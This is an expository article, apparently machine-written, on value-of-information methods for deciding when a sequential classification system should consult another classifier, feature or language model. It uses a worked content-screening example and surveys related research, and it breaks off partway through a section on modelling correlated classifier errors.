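# Value of information in sequential classification: deciding which classifier or observation to consult next

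## The decision to classify now or pay for another observation

Sequential classification is the problem of assigning an item to a class when a system can gather evidence about the item one piece at a time. The item may be a message on a discussion site, a medical image or a patient. Its correct class, the label, is unknown. The system can answer immediately, or it can first consult a source by measuring some property of the item, running a trained classifier on it, or asking a language model or a person. Each consultation requires money, time or computation, and most sources are sometimes wrong. After each result, the system uses the new evidence to decide again whether to answer or consult another source.

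In decision theory, the value of information is the expected reduction in the loss from the final decision if the decision-maker consults a source first. It is calculated before the consultation, and the query cost, meaning whatever one consultation uses up, is then subtracted. The sources have changed a good deal since statisticians first worked on this problem. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) treats prompted language models as noisy measuring instruments, with content moderation among the intended uses, but at each step its system still either stops and predicts or takes one more reading.

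### The formal problem

Let $y$ be the unknown label. The decision-maker starts with a prior $p(y)$, the probability of each label before consulting any source. For a screening system, this might be the share of past messages that broke the rules. The loss $L(a,y)$ is the penalty for giving answer $a$ when the label is $y$. Each source $s$ has a query cost $c_s$ and returns result $x$ with probability $P_s(x\mid y)$ on items whose label is $y$.

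*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) sets up this problem for language models that sort jobs into two classes, such as safe and unsafe prompts. Each model has a fee and two accuracies, one for each true label. The accuracies are separate because a model can be good at recognising violations but poor at recognising harmless messages, and the two kinds of mistake may carry very different penalties.

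After a result $x$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each label given everything observed so far:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\,P_s(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,P_s(x\mid y')}$$

With two labels, the arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability of the first label divided by the probability of the second. Each test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under the first label divided by its probability under the second. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, multiply the ratios of several tests together. This requires the tests to be independent given the label, meaning that once the true label is known, one test's result gives no further information about another's.

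The Bayes-optimal decision is the answer with the lowest expected loss under the current probabilities. Its expected loss is

$$R(p)=\min_a\sum_y p(y)\,L(a,y).$$

The best answer need not be the most probable label. For two labels and two answers, Heckerman and colleagues show that the decision-maker should act on a hypothesis when its probability exceeds $C/(C+B)$, where $C$ is the loss from acting if the hypothesis is false and $B$ is the gain from acting if it is true. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, this cut-off is well below one half.

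The value of information of source $s$ compares the expected loss of deciding now with the expected loss of deciding after the result, averaged over the results that might come back:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(s)=R(p)-\sum_x P_s(x)\,R\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad P_s(x)=\sum_y p(y)\,P_s(x\mid y).$$

The net value of source $s$ is $\mathrm{VOI}(s)-c_s$. A decision-maker with one query left should choose the source with the highest net value, or answer immediately if no net value is positive. Applying this rule repeatedly, as if each query were the last, is called myopic choice. The value of a source depends on the current probabilities, so it must be recalculated after every result.

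A source that always revealed the label would have the value of perfect information,

$$\mathrm{VPI}=R(p)-\sum_y p(y)\,\min_a L(a,y).$$

If correct answers incur no loss, the second term is zero and the value of perfect information is just $R(p)$, the expected loss of answering now. No source or combination of sources can be worth more than this, so it provides a quick first check. Guo and colleagues use it in their setting to let the system stop without further calculation when the expected loss of stopping is no larger than the cost of the least expensive available query.

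All of this requires losses and query costs to be in a common unit. Khalaf and colleagues choose a weight $\lambda$ and minimise the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the query cost, so $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between mistakes and dollars. Guo and colleagues express everything as a cost and add to each query's fee a charge for delaying other jobs waiting for the same model. Subtracting the cost from the value also assumes that the decision-maker's attitude to risk does not change as it spends, a condition that Heckerman and colleagues call the delta property. Minimising the expected total of losses and query costs satisfies this condition.

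### A worked example: screening a message

Suppose that one message in five on a platform violates its policy, so the prior probability of a violation is 0.2. Passing a violation incurs a loss of 5 units, blocking an acceptable message incurs a loss of 1, and correct decisions incur none. If $p$ is the probability of a violation, blocking has an expected loss of $1-p$ and passing has an expected loss of $5p$. The two are equal at $p=1/6$, and blocking is better above that. Without further evidence, the system should therefore block every message, even though four in five are acceptable. The expected loss is then 0.80 per message, compared with 1.00 for passing everything. Perfect information would reduce this loss to zero, so its value is 0.80 per message, and no classifier is worth calling if the call itself adds a loss greater than that.

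Two classifiers are available. Classifier A catches 90% of violations, clears 80% of acceptable messages and costs 0.05 per call. Classifier B classifies 95% of each kind correctly and costs 0.25 per call. Their errors are independent given the label.

Among 1,000 messages, 200 of them violations, A flags 180 violations and 160 acceptable messages. It clears the other 20 violations and 640 acceptable messages. A flagged message is a violation with probability 180/340, about 0.53, so the system blocks it. A cleared message is a violation with probability 20/660, about 0.03, so the system passes it. The 160 wrongful blocks at 1 unit each and 20 missed violations at 5 units each total 260 units, or 0.26 per message. A's value of information is therefore 0.80 − 0.26 = 0.54. With the fee, the total expected cost is 0.31.

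B on its own wrongly blocks 40 acceptable messages and misses 10 violations, for a loss of 90 units, or 0.09 per message. Its value of information is 0.71, higher than A's, but it costs five times as much to consult, which brings the total to 0.34 per message. A therefore has the higher net value, 0.49 to 0.46, even though B is the better classifier.

Calling both A and B on every message is worse than calling either alone. The prior odds of a violation are 0.25. A flag from A multiplies them by 4.5 and a clearance by 0.125; for B the factors are 19 and 1/19. If A flags and B clears, the odds are about 0.06, a probability of 0.056, and the system passes the message. If A clears and B flags, the odds are about 0.59, a probability of 0.37, and the system blocks it. Since the decision matches B's result whenever the two disagree, the loss from errors is 0.09, the same as with B alone, and A's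 fee raises the total to 0.39.

The better plan is to call A first and let its result decide whether B is worth calling.

Of the 340 messages that A flags, 160 are acceptable, so blocking them all gives a loss of 160 units, or 0.471 per flagged message. If the system calls B on all 340, B clears 152 of the acceptable messages and 9 of the violations. The system passes the messages that B clears and blocks the rest, including 8 acceptable ones. The loss falls to 9 × 5 + 8 = 53 units, or 0.156 per flagged message. Calling B is therefore worth about 0.315 per flagged message, which is more than its price of 0.25.

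Passing all 660 messages that A clears loses 100 units, or about 0.152 per message. B would catch 19 of the 20 remaining violations but wrongly block 32 messages, which would reduce the loss to 37 units, or 0.056 per message. Consulting B would therefore save about 0.095 per message but add 0.25, so the system should not consult it here. The calculation for B was unnecessary, because even perfect information about a cleared message would save only 0.152.

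Under this plan, the system pays A's fee on every message and B's fee on 34% of them, which comes to 0.135. Errors add 0.153, for a total of 0.288.

| Plan | Loss from errors | Query costs | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with no call | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A alone | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| B alone | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| A and B on every message | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| A, then B only after a flag | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.288 |

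The last plan loses more to errors than B alone, since it misses 29 violations in a thousand messages where B misses 10. It still has the lowest total cost because it incurs B's fee only on flagged messages, where a second opinion has a good chance of preventing a wrongful block. The order also matters, because a system that began with B would have no reason to call A. No output of A could change what the system did next, and its best total would be 0.34. A rule that fixes the next step after any sequence of results is called a policy, and the last plan has the lowest expected cost of all the policies available with these two classifiers.

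The figures depend heavily on the prior. If violations fall to 2% of messages and the classifiers stay the same, the system passes everything by default, at an expected loss of 0.10. A flag from A raises the probability of a violation about fourfold, to 0.084, which is still below the cut-off of 1/6. The system would pass the message whatever A returned, so A's value is zero. B can still change the decision, but its value is only 0.046. Heckerman and colleagues state the general rule that a test with two results has zero value if both resulting probabilities fall on the same side of the cut-off.

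### Why free information cannot raise the expected loss

None of the values above came out negative before the fees, and under two premises none ever can. The argument is short. Let $a_0$ be the best answer under the prior, and imagine a decision-maker that consults the source and then gives the answer $a_0$ regardless. Its expected loss is what it would have been without consulting, because the posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, average back to the prior:

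$$\sum_x P_s(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,L(a_0,y)=\sum_y p(y)\,L(a_0,y)=R(p).$$

A decision-maker that uses the result picks the best answer for each posterior. By definition that answer does at least as well under that posterior as $a_0$ does, so

$$R\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,L(a_0,y)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Multiplying by $P_s(x)$ and summing over the results gives $\sum_x P_s(x)\,R(p(\cdot\mid x))\le R(p)$, which means $\mathrm{VOI}(s)\ge 0$. The two sides are equal only if $a_0$ remains a best answer after every result that can occur.

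A graph of $R(p)$ also shows the value of consulting A. In the screening example, $R(p)$ is the smaller of $5p$ and $1-p$, so the graph rises steeply to a peak at $p = 1/6$ and then falls more gradually. Consulting A splits the prior of 0.2 into posteriors of 0.03 and 0.53. The straight line between the points on the graph at those two posteriors lies below the graph, and its height at 0.2 is 0.26, the expected loss with A. The graph's own height there is 0.8, so A's value is the difference, 0.54.

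The result concerns averages. In every thousand messages, consulting A causes the system to pass 20 violations that it would otherwise have blocked.

The first premise is that the decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the decision that is best for its posterior. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example where this premise fails. An agent thinks two states equally likely and can either do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take an action that yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability of the good state is above 3/5. A favourable signal should raise that probability to 9/16, which is not enough. An agent that overreacts and moves to 5/8 takes the action, with an expected payoff of about −1.9, whereas with no signal it would have done nothing and received 0. Whitmeyer also reports earlier results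 showing that an agent that underreacts, moving only part of the way to the correct posterior, never does worse with a signal than with none, though it can do worse with a more informative signal than with a less informative one.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth interprets the premise more strictly, requiring the agent to be certain beforehand that it will update correctly. An agent that sees some chance of updating incorrectly can have good reason to refuse free information, even if it would in fact have updated correctly.

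The second premise is that the prior and the probabilities $P_s(x\mid y)$ match how labels and results actually occur. The proof uses the same probabilities to choose the answers and to score them, so if they are wrong, it shows only that the decision-maker will *expect* no harm. Suppose the style of violations on the platform changes and A now catches only 30% of them, but the system's model still uses 90%, so it keeps passing whatever A clears. Missed violations now cost 0.70 per message and wrongful blocks 0.16, a total of 0.86 before any fee, compared with 0.80 for blocking everything unseen. With the correct figure, the system would have calculated a 0.18 probability that a cleared message is a violation, blocked it anyway, and valued A at zero.

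Misjudging how two quantities depend on each other can do the same damage. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) describes a driver who sees a truck braking in the next lane and ignores what the braking implies about a car hidden behind the truck. In this example, a driver who never looks at the truck stays in lane and has an expected loss of 0. A driver who looks but treats the hidden car as unrelated to the braking has an expected loss of 0.02, because that driver takes the braking as an opening to change lanes.

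The proof also relies on the freedom to disregard a result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) covers decision-makers that hold a set of probability distributions and guard against the worst of them. For these decision-makers, free information can have a negative value if they must act on the signal. A screening pipeline with a hard-wired rule to pass whatever A clears would be a parallel case. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the observation must not change the situation. A biopsy that harms the patient, or a delay during which a message spreads, breaks this condition, and the analyst then has to include the damage in the query cost.

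### Origins

Philosophers reached the non-negativity result by asking why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. The usual reference is a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, and to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson argued from repeated bets that a better-informed bettor can expect to gain at least as much as a less-informed one. Leonard Savage independently proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

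Statisticians came to the subject from the design of experiments. Abraham Wald's 1947 book on sequential analysis dealt with tests in which the investigator decides after each observation whether to take another, and Guo and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues both place their language-model systems in that tradition. In 1956 Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much an experiment teaches. He intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the label, descends from it. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analyzed the value of a sample to someone who must then act on it. Ronald Howard's 1966 article "Information Value Theory" dealt with how much a decision-maker should pay to remove an uncertainty. Diagnosis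 was an early use. Heckerman and colleagues mention a 1968 program for congestive heart failure and their own Pathfinder, which helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases and recommended a test only when its value exceeded its cost.

### The difference from active learning

Active learning is a related problem that uses much of the same mathematics. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes it as looking for the most useful data to train on. Typically, someone is paid to label the chosen examples. These labels improve the classifier's parameters, which helps it classify all later items. In sequential classification, the classifiers stay the same and the purchase informs the decision about one item. For example, the platform is buying an observation if it pays a moderator to look at a doubtful message before deciding whether to block it, but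 it is doing active learning if it pays the same moderator to label five hundred old messages so that A makes fewer mistakes next month.

Some recent work on active learning also values labels by their effect on decisions. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) values a training label by how much it lowers the classifier's future error rate per unit of cost. A label can be very informative about the parameters but have little value if it barely moves the boundary between the classes. A's flag at a 2% violation rate is the analogous case for a single item. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) extends the calculation to annotators who may decline to answer and whose refusals can be informative.

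The names do not always follow this division. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) has active learning in its title, but it studies how to choose tests one after another to identify a single unknown hypothesis. It defines the value of a test as the expected reduction in the risk of the best decision, the same quantity that measures the value of a call to A or B.

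## How a classifier's output differs from a feature as evidence

Much of the research on acquiring evidence about a single item concerns features, which are unknown properties of the item that the system pays to learn until it can classify the item. *Test-Cost Sensitive Naive Bayes Classification* (Chai, Deng and colleagues, 2004) applies this to a doctor with a new patient. Its program chooses tests myopically by net value, using a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that test results are independent given the label.

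Bilgic and Getoor (2014), in *Value of Information Lattice*, drop the independence assumption. They use a joint probability distribution over the label and all the features, and they value sets of features as well as single ones. Their introductory example has two features and a loss of 50 units for a wrong label. The probabilities they give imply that the first feature alone lowers the expected loss by 1.2, the second alone does not lower it, and the two together lower it by 5.4. The cost of acquiring a feature can also depend on which features were acquired earlier and what their values were. For example, a treadmill test is riskier for a patient found to have high cholesterol.

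The general name for this problem is active feature acquisition. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) defines it as follows. An item has features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ and a label $y$. Acquiring feature $a$ reveals $x_a$ at a cost $c_a$, and a policy chooses what to acquire and when to stop, to minimise the expected loss plus a weight times the total cost. Acquiring a feature reveals a value that was already fixed, so all the uncertainty is about the item's label and the features not yet acquired.

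### Trained classifiers as observations

Gao and Koller's *Active Classification based on Value of Classifier* treats each trained classifier as a possible observation. Running classifier $h$ on an item gives a response $M=h(D)$, where $D$ is the data the classifier reads. Like a blood test, this response has a value and a cost. The calls to A and B in the screening example were such observations.

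The platform has the text of the message before it calls A, and A's output is a function of that text. A blood test provides new information about the patient, but running A only computes a consequence of data the platform has already stored. An agent that had the text, knew how A worked and had unlimited computing power would know A's output before running it.

Information theory has a general result on this, the data-processing inequality. Let $I(Y;M)$ be the information gain about the label $Y$ from $M$. If $M$ depends on the label only through $D$, then

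$$I(Y;M\mid D)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;M)\le I(Y;D).$$

The first statement means that $M$ adds no information once $D$ is known, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) derives it in this form. The second means that processing can lose information about the label but cannot add any. Randomness in the processing does not help, because random variation unrelated to the label is not evidence about it.

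The same holds for the value of information. With $D$ in hand, the ideal agent has the posterior $p(y\mid D)$. After it runs the classifier, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid D,M)=\frac{p(y\mid D)\,P(M\mid y,D)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid D)\,P(M\mid y',D)}=p(y\mid D),$$

because $P(M\mid y,D)$ is the same for every label and cancels. The best answer stays the same, so the value of the call is zero.

Yet A's value came out at 0.54 per message, because the calculation started from the overall rate of violations, which does not depend on what this message says. The platform had stored the text but had not used it to update its probabilities. A's output is new information to a system that has only the overall rate, but it has no value to an agent that has already drawn every conclusion the text supports. The value of a classifier's output therefore depends on what the agent already knows, and it is positive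 only if that knowledge does not include the result of the classifier's computation.

The ideal agent must also know how texts relate to labels. A classifier's parameters contain information from its training examples, so a system without those examples could learn from the classifier's output even with unlimited compute. A platform is partly paying for this information when it calls another company's classifier or asks an experienced moderator. If the moderator can also see the sender's history, the verdict uses new data about the item, and the inequality with $D$ as the text alone no longer applies.

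Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. The observer is restricted to a family of predictors, and the usable information in some data is how much the data improves the best prediction that family can make. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of each other, and that the label is their product. The two inputs determine the label, but an observer limited to weighted sums of them can only guess, so they contain no usable information for this observer. If the product is supplied as a third input, the observer can predict the label perfectly. Computing the product has created one bit of usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for an observer with unlimited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*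 (2026) also attributes this conflict to the assumption of unlimited computation. Its simplest example is a cryptographic random-number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random to any observer with limited computing time.

### The value of computation

Decision theorists were assigning value to computations well before anyone applied the idea to trained classifiers. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, asked which further analysis of a primary decision would be most economical. I. J. Good independently proposed using the same principle to choose which lines of play a chess program should examine.

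Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once, but an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia. A computer already has her symptoms and a large probabilistic model of the physiology, but it still needs time to calculate the probability of respiratory failure that they imply.

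Let $\varphi$ be the probability that the program would report if it finished. Until then $\varphi$ is uncertain, and the program can describe it by a distribution $p(\varphi)$ with mean $\bar\varphi$. If it must recommend something now, it should act on $\bar\varphi$. Written with losses in place of their utilities, the expected value of finishing the calculation instantly is

$$R(\bar\varphi)-\int p(\varphi)\,R(\varphi)\,d\varphi .$$

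This is the value-of-information formula with the program's own future result as the observation. The 0.54 for A is an example, with 0.53 and 0.03 as the two possible values of $\varphi$. Real calculations take time, so Horvitz and colleagues also let the benefit of treating a patient in failure decline with delay. The probability at which treatment becomes the better choice therefore changes while the program runs.

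Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later treated a series of computations as one sequential decision problem. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. In the screening example, the myopic net value of A was 0.49. Their definition also counts the option of calling B after a flag. With that option, the total expected cost falls from 0.80 to 0.288, so A's value is 0.512.

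*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this. Its model consists of the unknown utilities of the possible actions and a set of computations, all with one joint probability distribution. Each computation is a random variable whose value is its result, even if the program is deterministic, because the agent does not know the result until it runs the program. It follows from the model that if each computation costs $c$, the average number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the screening example, perfect information is worth 0.80 and each call costs 0.05, so the optimal policy averages at most 16 calls per message.

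The theory of computation's value thus gives a reason for treating the output of a known program on known data as uncertain. The joint distribution then has to describe how the program's results vary with the truth, and this relationship must be estimated. For a classifier, developers usually estimate it from the classifier's outputs on past items with known labels. If the estimates are wrong, running the classifier can do harm, as it did when A's accuracy had changed but the system was still using the old estimate. Choosing what to compute also takes computation, which the simple formula leaves out.

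### What changes in practice

A classifier costs less to run when another has already computed the features it needs. Suppose B's first step converts the text into a long list of numbers, and this step accounts for 0.20 of B's price of 0.25. If another classifier has already used the same list, B costs only 0.05 more. After a clearance from A, B's value was about 0.095, which justifies the reduced price but not the full one. Gao and Koller therefore make a classifier's cost conditional on the set already run. In their scene-recognition test, computing all 184 features of an image took 52.6 seconds, while running the classifiers on them took 0.4 seconds.

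Sharing a feature can also make a group of classifiers worth running when no single member is. Suppose two classifiers use the same feature, which costs 0.20 to compute, and each then costs 0.01 to run. If each is worth 0.15 on its own and the pair is worth 0.25, a system that evaluates them one at a time will reject both, because each would cost 0.21. Together they cost 0.22, so the pair is worth running. Gao and Koller suggest, as future work, valuing a shared feature by the joint value of the classifiers built on it.

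A cholesterol reading is a measurement of the patient's blood, whereas a classifier's output of "violation" is a prediction of the label itself and may be wrong. The system should not simply adopt that prediction, or use the classifier's stated confidence as its own probability. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier, trained on data in which half the messages were violations, gives a message a score of 0.9. The score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and because the training odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 9. On a platform where one message in five is a violation, the prior odds are 0.25, so the posterior odds are 2.25 and the probability of a violation is 0.69. A classifier's value depends only on how its output relates to the label. With two labels, a classifier that is wrong 95% of the time is therefore as useful as B, provided that the system knows this and reverses its predictions.

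**Correlated errors.** Classifiers that read the same text can all be misled by the same joke or misspelling. In the extreme case, a platform unknowingly buys A twice under different names. After two flags, a system that assumes independence given the label multiplies the prior odds by 4.5 twice and arrives at a probability of 0.84. The second flag was certain once the first had appeared, so the correct figure is still 0.53. Features can also be dependent. Chai and colleagues warn that adding attributes to naive Bayes can increase the misclassification cost because its independence assumption is false. This harm appears only in the actual losses, not in the model's own calculation. *Dynamic Instance–Wise Classification in Correlated Feature Spaces* (Warahena Liyanage, Zois and Chelmis, 2021) uses a network of dependencies between features to avoid this problem. Part of the dependence between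 classifiers comes from how people built them, including the inputs and training examples they share. A designer can often foresee this and sometimes reduce it.

**Repeated questions.** Acquiring a feature a second time adds no information, and neither does rerunning a deterministic classifier on the same input. A language model that samples its answers, however, may give a different verdict the next time. Hay and colleagues allow for such sources by giving each possible action an unlimited supply of simulations, each a new random variable. Let $r(D)$ be the probability that the source outputs "violation" given $D$. If its answers are sampled independently, any number of repetitions can reveal at most $r(D)$. For example, if a model misclassifies a sarcastic message as a violation 70% of the time, a hundred calls will give a quite accurate estimate of that rate but won't correct the error.

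**Partial classifiers.** Many systems for large sets of classes use classifiers that each separate only two classes. The ten digits have 45 such pairs. Suppose one classifier distinguishes 3 from 8 with 95% accuracy and responds at random to a 1, and every mistake has a loss of 1. If the posterior is 0.45 for 3, 0.45 for 8 and 0.10 for 1, running the classifier reduces the expected loss from 0.55 to 0.145. If the posterior is instead 0.90 for 1 and 0.05 for each of the others, the best answer is 1 whatever the classifier returns, so running it does not reduce the expected loss. The calculation also requires knowing how the classifier responds to digits outside its pair, because it returns 3 or 8 even when shown a 1, and its accuracy on 3s and 8s does not indicate which.

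### The objection that an output is another feature column

One could reply that these differences need no separate theory. A table of past items with a column for each feature can also have a column for each classifier's output. The output on a given item is a fixed number that stays unknown until the system acquires it, which is how Aronsson and colleagues define a feature. The cost function that Bilgic and Getoor use can depend on what the system has already acquired, so it can represent shared computations. A joint distribution over the columns can represent correlated errors and partial classifiers, and each repeated call can have its own column. The features in Gao and Koller's scene-recognition test already include the outputs of trained programs, namely the responses of 177 object detectors.

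The objection is correct about the formalism, since replacing "output" with "feature" would not change any calculation so far in this section. The distinction still affects what goes into the table and how to interpret the numbers.

The raw data cannot go into the table as one more known column, because with an exact joint distribution, the data-processing inequality would then give every classifier column zero value of information. Bilgic and Getoor look for similar redundancies among features, such as a chest X-ray that makes a skin test for tuberculosis useless, and drop the redundant feature from consideration. For an ideal reasoner, a stored message makes every text classifier redundant in the same way. A working system has to leave the message out of its probability model or include only a crude summary of it. This is a decision about computation that the table does not show.

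There is also a floor under the expected loss that more classifiers cannot lower. Any procedure that reads only $D$, however many classifiers it combines and however well someone has trained them, has an expected loss of at least

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[R(p(\cdot\mid D))\big],$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of labels and data. In the screening example B alone has a loss of 0.09 per message. If the best possible reading of the text would still lose 0.06, then all further text classifiers together can save at most 0.03 per message on top of B. To get below 0.06, the platform has to obtain something new about the message, such as the sender's history or a complaint from a reader. A table that lists sender history and a sixth text classifier as two columns with prices gives no hint of this difference.

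Finally, developers can change a classifier column by retraining the model or rewording its prompt. This changes what a flag means, so the platform must estimate the column's relation to the label again, even though the messages are the same. Laboratory tests also change, but a developer can replace a classifier in an afternoon.

### Information Pursuit

*Information Pursuit* (Jahangiri, Yörük and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that keeps the facts about an item separate from the classifiers' outputs about it. The item is a photograph of a dining table, and the task is to determine which plates, glasses, bottles and utensils are on the table and where. The method builds on a 1996 algorithm for following roads in satellite images.

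Each possible question $q$ has two variables. The true answer $Y_q$, called an "annobit", is a hidden fact about the scene, such as whether a plate is visible in a certain patch of the image. The classifier output $X_q=h_q(I)$ is a computation on the image $I$. The computer has the whole image from the start, but the probability model does not include the pixels. It conditions only on the outputs of the classifiers run so far, which is why running another classifier has value.

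At each step, the program runs the classifier with the highest information gain about the whole set $Y$ of true answers, given the evidence $E$ so far:

$$I(X_q;Y\mid E)=H(X_q\mid E)-H(X_q\mid Y,E).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is. The first term is large when the current evidence leaves the output hard to predict. The second is small when the classifier is accurate, because the true answers then largely determine its output. A fairly poor classifier can therefore be the best choice if its output is unpredictable enough at that moment.

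Keeping the hidden answers in the model lets evidence about one patch inform predictions about others. The model includes typical layouts of dining tables, in which utensils lie beside plates, so a response that suggests a plate in one patch also changes the probability of a fork in the next. A data table with one column per classifier could also capture these relations, but replacing a classifier would then mean relearning them from the outputs. When the model includes the hidden answers, the layout model stays the same and only the link between $X_q$ and $Y_q$ needs a new estimate.

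A second run of the same classifier has zero information gain. But Jahangiri and colleagues also consider a rule that needs less computation, which ignores classifier errors when choosing a question and picks the one whose true answer is most uncertain. Under that rule, the program must exclude questions it has already asked, since a fallible classifier may leave the true answer as uncertain as before and the program would choose the same question again.

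The calculations rest on the strong assumption that all classifiers take the same resources to run, so information gain alone decides the order. The simplified formulas also assume that classifiers are independent given all the true answers. But the system covers an image with 1,036 patches at four sizes, and neighbouring patches of the same size overlap by 75%, so their classifiers read mostly the same pixels. A reflection that looks like a glass in one patch will probably look like a glass in the next. Still, the system reached accurate decisions after processing a small fraction of the patches, and it tended to examine large regions before small ones although it wasn't programmed to.

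*Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) leaves the image out of the final prediction for another reason, which is to let people read the list of questions and answers as the explanation. A vision-language model answers questions such as whether a picture contains wings, and the system predicts the class from the answers alone. The system does not model a hidden true answer. If the vision-language model wrongly answers "no wings", the classifier takes that answer as the feature's value and learns what such answers usually mean for the label.

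### Features first, then classifiers or experts

Ekanayake and Zois have built two systems that acquire features first and consult classifiers afterwards, but the systems use the classifiers in quite different ways. The earlier one, described in *Sequential Datum–wise Feature Acquisition and Classifier Selection* (Ekanayake, Zois and Chelmis, 2023), acquires features one at a time in a fixed order and updates the posterior after each. When it stops, it either assigns the label with the lowest expected loss or passes the acquired features to one of several more powerful classifiers. In the paper's two-class illustration, the system labels the item itself if the posterior probability of the first label is below about 0.2 or above about 0.7, and passes it on otherwise.

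The system then uses the powerful classifier's answer as the final label, without combining it with the posterior. The classifier is therefore one of the available ways to decide rather than an observation, and the system needs to estimate how likely the classifier is to be wrong given the features acquired.

The later system, described in Ekanayake and Zois's *Sequential Acquisition of Features and Experts for Datum–Wise Classification*, treats classifiers as observations and calls them experts. The experiments use five standard classifiers, including a decision tree and logistic regression. The system uses the posterior from the feature stage as the prior for the expert stage. It consults the experts one by one, multiplies in the probability of each expert's decision given the label, and stops when the penalty for consulting another expert would exceed the expected reduction in loss.

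Every expert uses the same features that produced the posterior. If that posterior were exact, the experts could add no information, by the data-processing inequality, and consulting them would do harm because the update would count the same evidence again. Suppose two labels are equally common and the features of every item support one of them with a correct posterior of 0.8. An expert that always names the better-supported label is right 80% of the time, so its decision has a likelihood ratio of 4. The system multiplies the posterior odds of 4 by this ratio and gets 16, a probability of 0.94, when the correct probability is still 0.80. After five such experts, the system's probability would exceed 0.999.

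In practice the feature posterior is not exact. The first stage multiplies the probabilities of individual features given the label, which ignores interactions between features that a decision tree can pick up. The experts can then add real information through computation, mixed with some that the system has already counted. On six datasets Ekanayake and Zois report accuracy up to 56% higher than existing ensemble methods, with 88% fewer features and 80% fewer experts on average. The extra computation evidently helped, but they scored the system on accuracy and on how much it acquired, neither of which measures whether its probabilities were too extreme. Double counting can leave the most probable label unchanged and still make the system stop too early, or choose badly when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. To avoid double counting, the system would have to estimate how likely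 each expert's decision is given both the label and the posterior it already holds.

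## Modelling how classifiers err together

To value a call to B after A has flagged a message, the system must forecast what B will return and how each possible result would change the probability of a violation. Let $e$ stand for the results so far. For a source $s$ that the system has not yet consulted,

$$P(x_s\mid e)=\sum_y p(y\mid e)\,P(x_s\mid y,e),\qquad p(y\mid e,x_s)=\frac{p(y\mid e)\,P(x_s\mid y,e)}{P(x_s\mid e)}.$$

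Both formulas contain $P(x_s\mid y,e)$, the probability of result $x_s$ on items with label $y$ for which the earlier sources returned $e$. B's overall error rates do not determine this probability.

In every 1,000 messages of the screening example, A wrongly flags 160 acceptable messages and misses 20 violations, while B wrongly flags 40 and misses 10. If all 50 of B's errors fall on messages that A flagged, B is worth only 0.21 per flagged message, less than its price of 0.25. If none do, B is worth 0.47, as much as perfect information. The earlier figure of 0.315 came from assuming that A and B err independently given the label, but the same error rates are compatible with any value from 0.21 to 0.47.

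The calculation therefore needs a joint distribution over the label and all the classifiers' outputs. For two labels and nine binary classifiers, its full table has 1,023 free probabilities. Practical models differ mainly in how they reduce the number that must be estimated.

### Error tables and how to estimate them without labels

The simplest model gives each classifier its own confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of each output given each label. It also assumes that the classifiers' outputs are independent given the label, so $P(x_s\mid y,e)$ reduces to $P_s(x_s\mid y)$. For $J$ classifiers and $K$ labels, *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) counts $(JK+1)(K-1)$ free parameters, which is 19 for the nine classifiers above. Guo and colleagues use this model with a separate table for each type of job. Under this model, the router needs only the current posterior to predict the output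 of a language model it has not yet used.

If past items have known labels, a table can be filled in by counting. A sample of 500 labelled messages contains about 100 violations, enough to estimate A's 90% catch rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

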